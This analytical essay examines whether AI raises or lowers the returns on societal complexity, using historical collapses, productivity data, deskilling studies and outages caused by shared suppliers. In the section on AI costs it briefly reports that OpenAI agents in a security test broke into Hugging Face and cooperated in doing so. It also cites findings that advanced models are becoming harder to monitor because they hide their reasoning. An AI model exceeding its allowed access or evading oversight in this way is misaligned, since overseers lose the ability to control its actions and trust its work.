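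The failure stopped at the French border because automatic switches separated the Spanish grid quickly enough to protect the rest of Europe, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Backup power kept data centres in Spain and Portugal running, but Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) note in *SPARC* that traffic at four large internet exchanges still fell by between 33 and 70 per cent. Many of the users and networks that normally connected through them presumably had no electricity. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola.

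Ten minutes after the blackout, the connection with France restored power to a substation at Hernani, in the Basque Country, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Some power stations that should have been able to start without outside electricity failed to, but Portugal had power again within 12 hours and all of Spain within 16.

Even this short failure probably killed people. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain that day and over the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

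The blackout fits the dependence claim much better than the fall of Roman Britain does, because the failure started with the technique and spread to everything that relied on it. But the blackout lasted less than a day, and the engineers still had their skills and nearly all their equipment, so it provides little evidence about a failure that lasts for years.

### When few people can farm

In most agrarian societies, at least four out of five people worked the land. If trade broke down, they lost their good pots and their market, but they could still grow food. In rich countries today, fewer than one person in twenty farms, and those who do need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2023) estimates that losing such supplies worldwide could reduce harvests by about 35 to 50 per cent. Townspeople couldn't simply replace the machines,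 because most have no land, tools or experience.

Industrial societies can also store far more knowledge than agrarian ones, move food across oceans and call on specialists in other countries. So although the agrarian cases show how techniques disappear, they are a poor guide to how much harm the loss would do in an industrial society. The Soviet Union and Cuba provide better evidence of that harm, because both were industrial economies whose supply networks failed for years.

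The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 turned one country into fifteen. Soviet planners had often relied on a single factory to supply a part to the whole union. When the planning system ended, that factory's customers might find that it had closed, raised its price or ended up in a foreign country. In *Disorganization* (1997), the economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer explained why this does most harm to complicated products. If each supplier delivers 95 per cent of the time, a factory that needs parts from 20 suppliers can work only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of the time. They found that output fell further in industries with more complicated supply chains.

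Russia's economy shrank by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. Men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years to under 58 by 1994, though alcohol and stress seem to have contributed more than hunger. Most power stations, railways and schools kept working. Millions of families had small plots of land, which by the late 1990s produced about nine-tenths of the country's potatoes. Growth returned in 1999, after oil prices began to rise and a fall in the rouble made Russian goods cheaper than imports.

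Broken supply chains explain much of this hardship but not the end of the Soviet state. Roman lists competition with the United States among the explanations for its collapse, and national movements and a failed coup in August 1991 also contributed. Production had started to fall before the breakup, so supply shortages may have weakened the state too, but the worst damage came afterwards, as in Britain.

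Cuba had some of the most mechanised farms in Latin America, and it relied on the Soviet bloc for most of its trade and nearly all its oil. Between 1989 and 1993, its imports fell by about three-quarters and its economy shrank by about a third. As supplies ran short, tractors stood idle, power cuts became routine, and the average daily diet fell from about 2,900 calories to about 1,900. More than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease, linked to poor diet, that often damaged their sight.

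Cuba's government survived, and its rationing system kept distributing what food there was. The country imported over a million bicycles from China, turned empty city land into gardens and roughly doubled its number of working oxen. Older farmers who still knew how to train oxen could teach younger ones, because Cuba had adopted tractors on a large scale only about thirty years earlier. After eighty years of tractors, few people who knew how would have been alive to teach it.

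But oxen and gardens did not replace what Cuba had lost. The country still imported much of its food, and its recovery from 1994 onwards owed a lot to tourism, farmers' markets and money from relatives abroad. From 2000 it also received cheap oil from Venezuela.

North Korea lost Soviet supplies at about the same time and did much worse. Its farms relied heavily on fertiliser and electric pumps, and floods in 1995 added to the damage. The famine that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly many more. Cuba had a warmer climate and a government more willing to let people earn and trade, so the difference can't be due to its fallback alone. The North Korean government also survived. Losing an essential supply can cause terrible suffering without ending a state, let alone leading to a collapse in Tainter's sense.

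Britain, Cuba and Spain all recovered with help from places that still had the masons, oil or electricity they lacked. Homer-Dixon's team warns that such help would be scarce if a failure affected most of the world at once. Suppose two regions each have a crisis in one year out of 20. If the crises are independent, both regions will be in crisis in only one year out of 400, but if the crises always coincide, it will be one year out of 20, and neither region will be able to help the other. The argument is sound, but there is no historical case of such a worldwide failure, so nobody knows how well an industrial society would recover from one.

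### The transfer test

A mechanism that operated in Roman Britain or in Cuba may not operate in a different society today. It is reasonable to apply one only if it meets three conditions, which together make up the transfer test:

1. Past cases support the mechanism.
2. The conditions that made it work then also exist now.
3. There is present evidence of its intermediate steps.

A convincing story about collapse can be false, so it needs support from past cases. The story that Rapa Nui's people destroyed their own society seemed plausible until researchers examined the population evidence. The cases also have to support the specific claim being made. Post-Roman Britain supports the claim that losing skills deepens a collapse and delays recovery, but not that it starts one.

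For a historical comparison to hold, the conditions have to match, because the same failure can do very different harm. Russian families could grow potatoes because they had plots of land, which most people in London or Tokyo lack. Differences can also make a modern society safer, since people today can order a manual or hire a teacher from another continent, and a British potter in 450 could not.

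Even when present conditions match those of a past loss, the outcome can differ because people can notice a danger and act on it. After the 2025 blackout, Spain began to let solar and wind plants help control the voltage, so a forecast based only on how the grid worked that April would already be out of date. Looking for the intermediate steps of a loss shows whether one is under way. If specialists are losing their customers, orders should fall first, then workshops should close and stop training apprentices, and eventually nobody should be able to do the work unaided. When people hand a task to a machine, including an AI system, the equivalent check is to switch the machine off for a day and see who can still do the job.

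## Whether AI raises or lowers the return on complexity

If the complexity claim applies to AI, societies will spend more and more on AI systems for less and less return, leaving fewer reserves for an emergency. Rome offers some support for this prediction because its costs kept rising after its profitable conquests ended, although nobody has measured the returns. But history also supports the opposite prediction, since coal and produce from other continents gave Europe the resources to sustain complexity again. The answer therefore depends on present evidence, especially on whether AI saves more by solving problems than people spend building, powering and supervising it.

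### Two predictions from one theory

indi.ca's *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* makes the popular argument that AI is a late and costly layer of complexity. The essay groups AI with self-checkout tills and reusable rockets as inventions that complicate existing technology without creating anything new. It quotes Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve and thought that replacing low-wage jobs with very expensive machines was the opposite of what earlier inventions had done. The essay gives the example of asking ChatGPT to tidy the formatting of a quotation, which takes five minutes by hand. This example shows that people can waste the technology, but not that its average return is low.

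Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, offers a numerical version. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as the latest of 14 great milestones since people tamed fire. He calculates the complexity that each one added as

ΔC = I ÷ ΔT

where ΔT is the time until the next milestone and I is importance, which he assumes is equal for all of them. A milestone that precedes the next by 10 years therefore adds ten times as much complexity as one that precedes it by 100. The bell-shaped curve that he fits to the results peaks at about the present. A later paper, Modis (2026), warns of growing fragility and diminishing returns. But the curve only describes how closely events are spaced on a list, which he compiled from sources including a Nobel laureate and ChatGPT. It includes no costs or benefits, so it can't show that returns are falling.

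The opposite argument also starts from Tainter. In lecture slides titled *The Fundamental Question of Sustainability*, he argues that rapid innovation is a recent exception in history, and that it can continue only if energy stays cheap and the returns to innovation stay constant or rise. He expects neither condition to last, "barring unforeseen developments". AI could be such a development if it makes research cheaper. Elhefnawy's *Rising Complexity, Diminishing Returns, Shrinking Slack* (2018) uses Tainter's theory to argue that the world economy has become more fragile since the 1970s, then considers whether AI and renewable energy might reverse the trend. Tainter has been reluctant to apply his theory to current events, according to Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026).

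### Research before AI

Several studies of the decades before modern AI suggest that research was yielding less for the same effort. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) examined American patents and concluded that optimism about future innovation might be unwarranted. Tainter and his colleagues later studied three million patents from the United States and abroad. Gilbert writes in *The End of Invention?* that patent applications in the mid-1970s commonly came from one person or a small group, but that teams have since grown much larger and the number of patents per inventor has dropped steeply.

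The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who divide economic growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated in a 2017 draft that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole American economy, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

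Much of that fall comes from the definition of research productivity. It is percentage growth per researcher, so it would have dropped 23-fold even if growth had stayed the same. Suppose an economy grows from $1 trillion to $20 trillion, its number of researchers also rises 20-fold, and research adds 2 per cent a year throughout. Measured productivity falls by 95 per cent, yet each researcher still adds as many dollars of output as before. Tainter's theory is about benefits and costs, so the factor of 41 greatly overstates the support for it.

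Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether research has become less productive. They matched patents to nearly all American companies and found that the number of patents per dollar of research had risen since 1977. It fell only among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier researchers had relied on. When a company doubled its research budget in the late 1970s, it typically got about 20 per cent more patents, but by the 2010s it got about 40 per cent more. Returns still diminish as a company spends more, as Tainter would expect, but less steeply than they did in the 1970s.

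However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the number of patents rose while creative patents and productivity growth declined. Fort's team checked for this by counting breakthrough patents and citations from other companies, and found similar increases per research dollar. They conclude that growth slowed for other reasons, perhaps because companies now benefit less from one another's ideas.

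How much AI can help depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If good ideas have become scarce, millions of artificial researchers could help a great deal. If the problem is putting ideas to use, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests it may be, adding researchers will do much less.

### What became cheaper in 2026

Some kinds of problem-solving take far less labor now than when those studies' data ended. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to write computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 free software libraries. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because some of the new proofs cover only inputs up to a certain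 size.

GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, writing more than 800,000 lines of new code, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work with help from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. He thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At $200,000 a year per engineer, a team of five would have cost $1 million to $2 million.

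In mathematics, research on multiplying large tables of numbers had been yielding diminishing returns. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps by the school method. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, but recent improvements were tiny. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI used AI to reduce it to 2.25 and to prove that no method can do better, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. This is a great theoretical advance, but it may not save anyone money soon, because earlier record-breaking methods were faster only on impractically large tables.

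AI also seems to be speeding up AI research. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but it is still better evidence than employees' impressions. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Even a reliable doubling would not prove that returns had risen. If Anthropic's research spending tripled over the same period, each dollar would buy a third less progress.

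These results refute the claim that AI only adds complications. But they come mostly from work that a computer can check quickly, by verifying a proof or comparing a new program with the old one. Much of the complexity Tainter studied was in armies, courts and tax offices, where nobody can test overnight whether a new measure works.

### What AI costs

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total is spread over many years, with some leases running up to 30, and includes some items unrelated to AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per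 cent of American GDP a year. That is a larger share than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) adds that companies increasingly pay for it with kinds of debt that hide the risk.

Energy is harder to judge. In McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, the energy analyst Amory Lovins points to an earlier scare. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, which proved far too high. Tainter worries more about the energy that people spend to get energy. By his figures, American oil and gas wells yielded about 100 units for each unit spent in the 1940s, and now yield about 15. The share left over for everything else is

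1 − 1 ÷ (energy obtained per unit spent)

which has fallen from 99 per cent to 93. That is a small loss for such a large drop in the ratio. For tar sands, which yield three units for every two spent, only 33 per cent is left. Data centres would run into Tainter's energy limit if they had to rely on sources that poor, but the decline so far is not enough to make AI unaffordable.

People also have to supervise AI systems and protect others from them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR had to investigate how the agents had cooperated. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. This is the pattern Tainter describes, in which a solution creates a new problem that needs new specialists.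 The auditors will cost little compared with the data centres, but supervision work could grow with the number of agents.

### The gains so far

AI has made the American economy larger, but mostly because companies are spending money on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Including the extra consumer spending caused by higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Neither figure measures a return on complexity, because this spending raises GDP whether or not the AI proves useful.

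The return would appear as higher productivity, and Furman finds the signs of that "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, while American output per hour grew by roughly 14 per cent (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that he could find no "AI miracle" in the figures. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also think that the causes of the recent improvement in productivity probably predate generative AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had affected operating profit at all, no more than before.

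Optimists reply that large gains usually come late. According to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which productivity falls while companies reorganise, then rises. Electricity followed a similar course. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that manufacturers had arranged their factories around one large engine that drove all the machines by belts, and that electric motors brought gains only once manufacturers redesigned the buildings. Furman sees signs of such a delay today. He thinks some companies have become less productive while they learn to use AI, most hardly use it, and perhaps 10 per cent have already gained a lot.

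By a rough calculation, spending 3.63 per cent of GDP on AI every year would be justified only if AI eventually made yearly output at least that much higher than it would otherwise have been. That is about seven times the contribution Furman estimated in July. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. If AI supplied all of that increase, output would reach the required level in about four years, but at the pace of the past few years it would take decades. Foreign customers will pay for part of the buildout, so the gain the United States needs may be lower.

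### How cheaper solutions can add complexity

When something becomes cheaper, people often buy so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call a rebound effect. In the earlier example, a new fuel halved the cost of complexity and raised the best level of complexity from C = 100 to C = 400. Suppose that AI halves the cost instead, and that the society expands to this new level.

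| | Best level of complexity | Benefits | Costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| With AI | 400 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each unit costs half as much, but the society uses four times as many, so its total costs double. Its reserves also double, so it is still better off. The danger is that it now depends on the lower cost. If the cost per unit returned to its old level, a society at C = 400 would have nothing left over.

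Radiology already shows a rebound. Mihov points out that hospitals want more radiologists because AI lets each one handle many more images, although people had expected its ability to read scans to make radiologists useless. Patients benefit if the extra scans find treatable illnesses, but otherwise the hospital has only added work. Such growth can also be hard to reverse. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* describes a "ratchet effect", in which a network becomes more useful as more people join it, until anyone who leaves is cut off from much of ordinary life.

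Competition can make AI worthwhile for each company even when it brings society nothing. Suppose two companies evenly split a market worth 100, and either can spend 10 on AI-written advertising to take 20 from its rival. If only one does this, it has 60 and its rival has 30. If both do it, they still split the market evenly, but each has 40 instead of 50. Whichever company stopped first would drop to 30, so both continue, much like the European states that enlarged their armies and reached a stalemate. The software proofs are different, because everyone who uses a free library gains when somebody removes its flaws.

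The AI buildout also imposes costs on people who don't use AI. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that AI companies' demand has pushed up memory chip prices, and that consumer electronics makers are passing the increase on to their customers. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy*, argues that the demand for capital raises the cost of borrowing, which reduces investment in other industries. An AI company's profits can therefore overstate what society has gained.

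### Measurements that would separate the two arguments

Both arguments predict heavy spending in the next few years, so more data centres will not show which is right. The following measurements could.

| Measurement | If AI restores returns | If AI is a costly extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Research results per dollar, including computing | Rise in many fields, including medicine | Rise only where a computer can check the results, or fall as spending grows |
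| Output for a given amount of labour and capital | Grows faster for years after the building boom | Grows no faster than before |
| Cost of checking and securing AI, per finished task | Falls | Rises, or stays so high that it cancels the savings |
| Cost of public services, such as deciding a court case | Falls without a loss of quality | Stays the same or rises as AI generates more claims and paperwork |
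| Public debt and emergency reserves | Governments have more to spare | Governments have less to spare |

The second measurement counts capital as well as labour because output per worker can rise simply when companies buy more machines. The last is closest to Tainter's theory but the hardest to interpret, because a government can take on debt because of a war or a tax cut unrelated to AI. Researchers would have to compare countries or industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and decide in advance how large a difference would count.

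A stock market crash would not show whether AI raises or lowers the return on complexity. Furman's model implies that losing both the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares would roughly reverse their effect on GDP, but faster. Investors could lose a great deal even if AI had made research permanently cheaper, just as many railway companies went bankrupt but left tracks that people used for generations. Chips wear out much sooner than tracks, so the benefit would last only if somebody could still afford to replace them.

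## Skill loss, shared suppliers and fallback under dependence on AI

Even if AI permanently reduces the resources needed to sustain complexity, societies could come to depend on it too heavily, as Roman Britain did on its large potteries. Past cases support parts of this claim, so whether it applies to AI now depends on present evidence. It applies only if people lose the skills they hand to AI, many users lose their AI at once, and too few of them can carry on without it.

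### Doctors who work with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at finding adenomas without it. Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021, then used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after.

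The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, and a gap this large would seldom arise by chance alone (p = 0.009).

However, the clinics had changed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

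Another result is evidence against skill loss. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below their earlier rate without it. If they had only become worse at working alone, their results with AI should have been at least as good as before.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

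| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The 31 per cent fall seen in Poland lies outside that range, so a lasting loss that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

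Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the loss of skill would not be permanent, but doctors could still do worse during a sudden outage. The experienced Norwegian doctors' final examinations came on average about four months after their examinations with AI, so the trial provides little evidence about the period just after AI is withdrawn.

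Neither study shows what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that such training improved later performance, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

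### Learning with AI

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI or not, which removes many of the problems with the Polish study. In one trial, described by Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Students who lost access to the ordinary chatbot then scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. Students who had used the version with hints largely avoided this harm.

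Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems and took the AI away without warning before the last three. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent in the group without AI. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to six points, 71 against 77 per cent. Participants also earned the same whether or not they solved anything, and the session took about 15 minutes, so some of them may have lost patience rather than skill.

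Professional programmers also learned less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. The half with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably why they learned more.

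Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI for this scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without it straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Rule-breaking during the test may explain about a fifth of this gain. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, which could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Across 14 other studies, the average effect was also a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or about two points on a test where two-thirds of students score between 40 and 60. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, though, so the average may not hold for ordinary chatbots.

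The purpose of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on it, while Liu's participants had no reason to learn anything. How people use the AI also seems to matter. Among Liu's participants, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it altogether solved 89 per cent, well above the group that never had it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

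*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gets around this problem by randomly making AI help with logic puzzles cheap for some people and expensive for others. Average scores rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. This order is consistent with easy help reducing practice, but the statistical support is weak.

Few studies last long enough to show whether people lose a skill they already have. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session. One exception is *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a trial in which lawyers repeated drafting tasks after three months and raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers did better unaided after using the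 AI, but junior lawyers did not. If that pattern holds generally, today's experts may keep their skills while their successors learn too little to replace them.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test. An employer would introduce an AI tool to its teams in random order, then occasionally switch it off and count how many planted errors each team found without it. Comparing teams that had used the tool for different lengths of time would separate lost skill from changes in the work.

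### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills, such as shoeing horses and using slide rules, without coming to harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that pooled evidence from earlier technologies points against a general loss of ability. This is a strong argument against treating every forgotten skill as a danger.

Replacing a skill with a technology is unsafe if the technology can stop working for longer than people can wait. Pocket calculators safely replaced slide rules because they do not all break at once. An attack on navigation satellites, however, could affect every ship at the same time. Partly for that reason, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, after having dropped the subject.

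The reply also fails if people need the old skill to check the new tool. A programmer who never has to write code may still have to notice errors in the AI's code, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users learned least about finding errors. Checking is also becoming harder for experts. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

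An obsolete task may also be how people learn one that still matters. If AI takes over a law firm's routine drafting, the firm saves money for years because its partners learned their trade before AI. The firm finds out what lawyers used to learn from that drafting only when those partners retire.

### When every user has the same supplier

Suppose 100 firms each do a task in their own way, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. On average one firm fails per day, and they almost never all fail together. If all of them switch to one AI supplier with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each day, the average drops to one firm failure every ten days. But the failures now come all at once, because the supplier fails about once every three years and stops all 100 firms when it does.

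The switch is a clear improvement if the harm depends only on the number of failures. It may not be if failures do more harm when they coincide, because customers cannot go to a competitor and firms cannot help one another. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of firms that stop on the same day. The average daily harm is then about 2 with separate systems and

0.001 × 100² = 10

with the shared supplier. The shared system fails a tenth as often and does five times as much harm.

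On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many could not restart. They were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included many that ran airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Technicians only had to delete one file to repair a machine, but they often had to do it by hand on each one. Most of the machines were working again within about a week.

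AI services also depend on shared suppliers, though CrowdStrike's failure involved no AI model. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database in Virginia. Apps and banks in several countries stopped working, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a file used by its machine-learning system for telling people from bots grew too large for its software to handle. Although rival companies run ChatGPT and Claude, both became unavailable to many users for several hours.

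A second AI supplier is a weaker safeguard than it looks when both suppliers rely on the same third company. If two suppliers each fail on one day in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will be down on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If both rely on a third company that fails on one day in 10,000, both will be down about once in 27 years.

Sharing a model can also spread mistakes without an outage. If 100 banks use the same model and it fails to detect a new kind of fraud, a criminal can use the same trick on all of them. The banks don't turn to their fallback because the model is still running.

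Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also warn that harm can spread between sectors once companies build AI into their infrastructure, and that the dominance of a few models makes this worse. But their expert assessment concerns environmental damage rather than outages. It draws on a literature review and uses six interviews only as illustrations. It supports the idea that AI can pass harm from one system to another, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a cascade of failures is.

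### Who can still do the work?

AI is widespread, but most people do not yet depend on it at work. Contractor and Reyes put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 900 million. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it daily. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do over 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms.

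If every AI service stopped tomorrow, most employees could probably do their jobs much as they did a few years ago. That is because the technology is recent, not because anyone planned for it, and employees will lose this ability unless somebody maintains it. Some new work also has no older method to return to. For example, when AI writes a large program, perhaps no one has ever understood all of it.

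Aviation has the most experience with deliberately maintaining a fallback. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude and lost control, and all 228 people on board died. US airlines must now train pilots in simulators to fly by hand when speed readings are unreliable.

Reliance on automation may weaken mental skills more than physical ones. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still handle the aircraft well, but the pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next, which the computer normally did for them. A drill that practises only the physical task might therefore miss the main weakness.

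Hospitals keep paper forms to use when their computers fail. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advised them to prepare for four weeks or more without critical technology. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and to plan how they would leave a supplier that provides an essential service. Such planning is useful when one supplier fails, but it helps much less if all the suppliers are down and the staff have forgotten how to assess a loan.

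Firms will tend to keep too little fallback if the choice is left to them. Suppose trained reserve staff cost a company $1 million a year and would save it $30 million in an outage that happens once in 50 years. The reserve is worth only $600,000 a year to the company, so the company drops it. If the same outage would also cost its customers $40 million, the reserve is worth $1.4 million a year to the company and its customers combined, and dropping it leaves society worse off. This is a good argument for compulsory drills where an outage would harm many outsiders, such as in payments or electricity. The argument is weak for routine office tasks such as writing letters, where an outage would harm few outsiders.

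Experts disagree about how well people would cope with a much larger role for AI. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of the experts surveyed expected people to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, while about half were more hopeful. The 386 respondents were not a random sample, and they were giving opinions about the future. A trial that switched AI off for a day at a few hundred workplaces would be more informative.

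### Could the loss last?

The evidence for a risk of severe disruption is much stronger than the evidence for a risk of lasting collapse. Shared suppliers have already failed, and a longer outage in a society with fewer trained people could kill many people. But engineers fixed each failure within days, because they still had their skills and equipment. Lasting collapse would require a failure that outlasted emergency supplies, affected most of the world, and left too few people able to do essential work or restore the AI.

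AI models are easier to preserve than the skills of Roman potters. A model is a set of files that companies can copy to several continents, and many people already run freely available models on their own machines. The computers that run them are harder to replace because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war could stop production for years. Existing chips would fail gradually. If 15 per cent of them wore out each year, about half would still work after four years, which would leave time to ration them and retrain people.

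Knowledge could also decline even if the AI works perfectly. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work out answers for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. If they get answers from AI instead, they stop adding to it, and it may settle at a low level. More accurate AI can then leave people worse off. The article mentions a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

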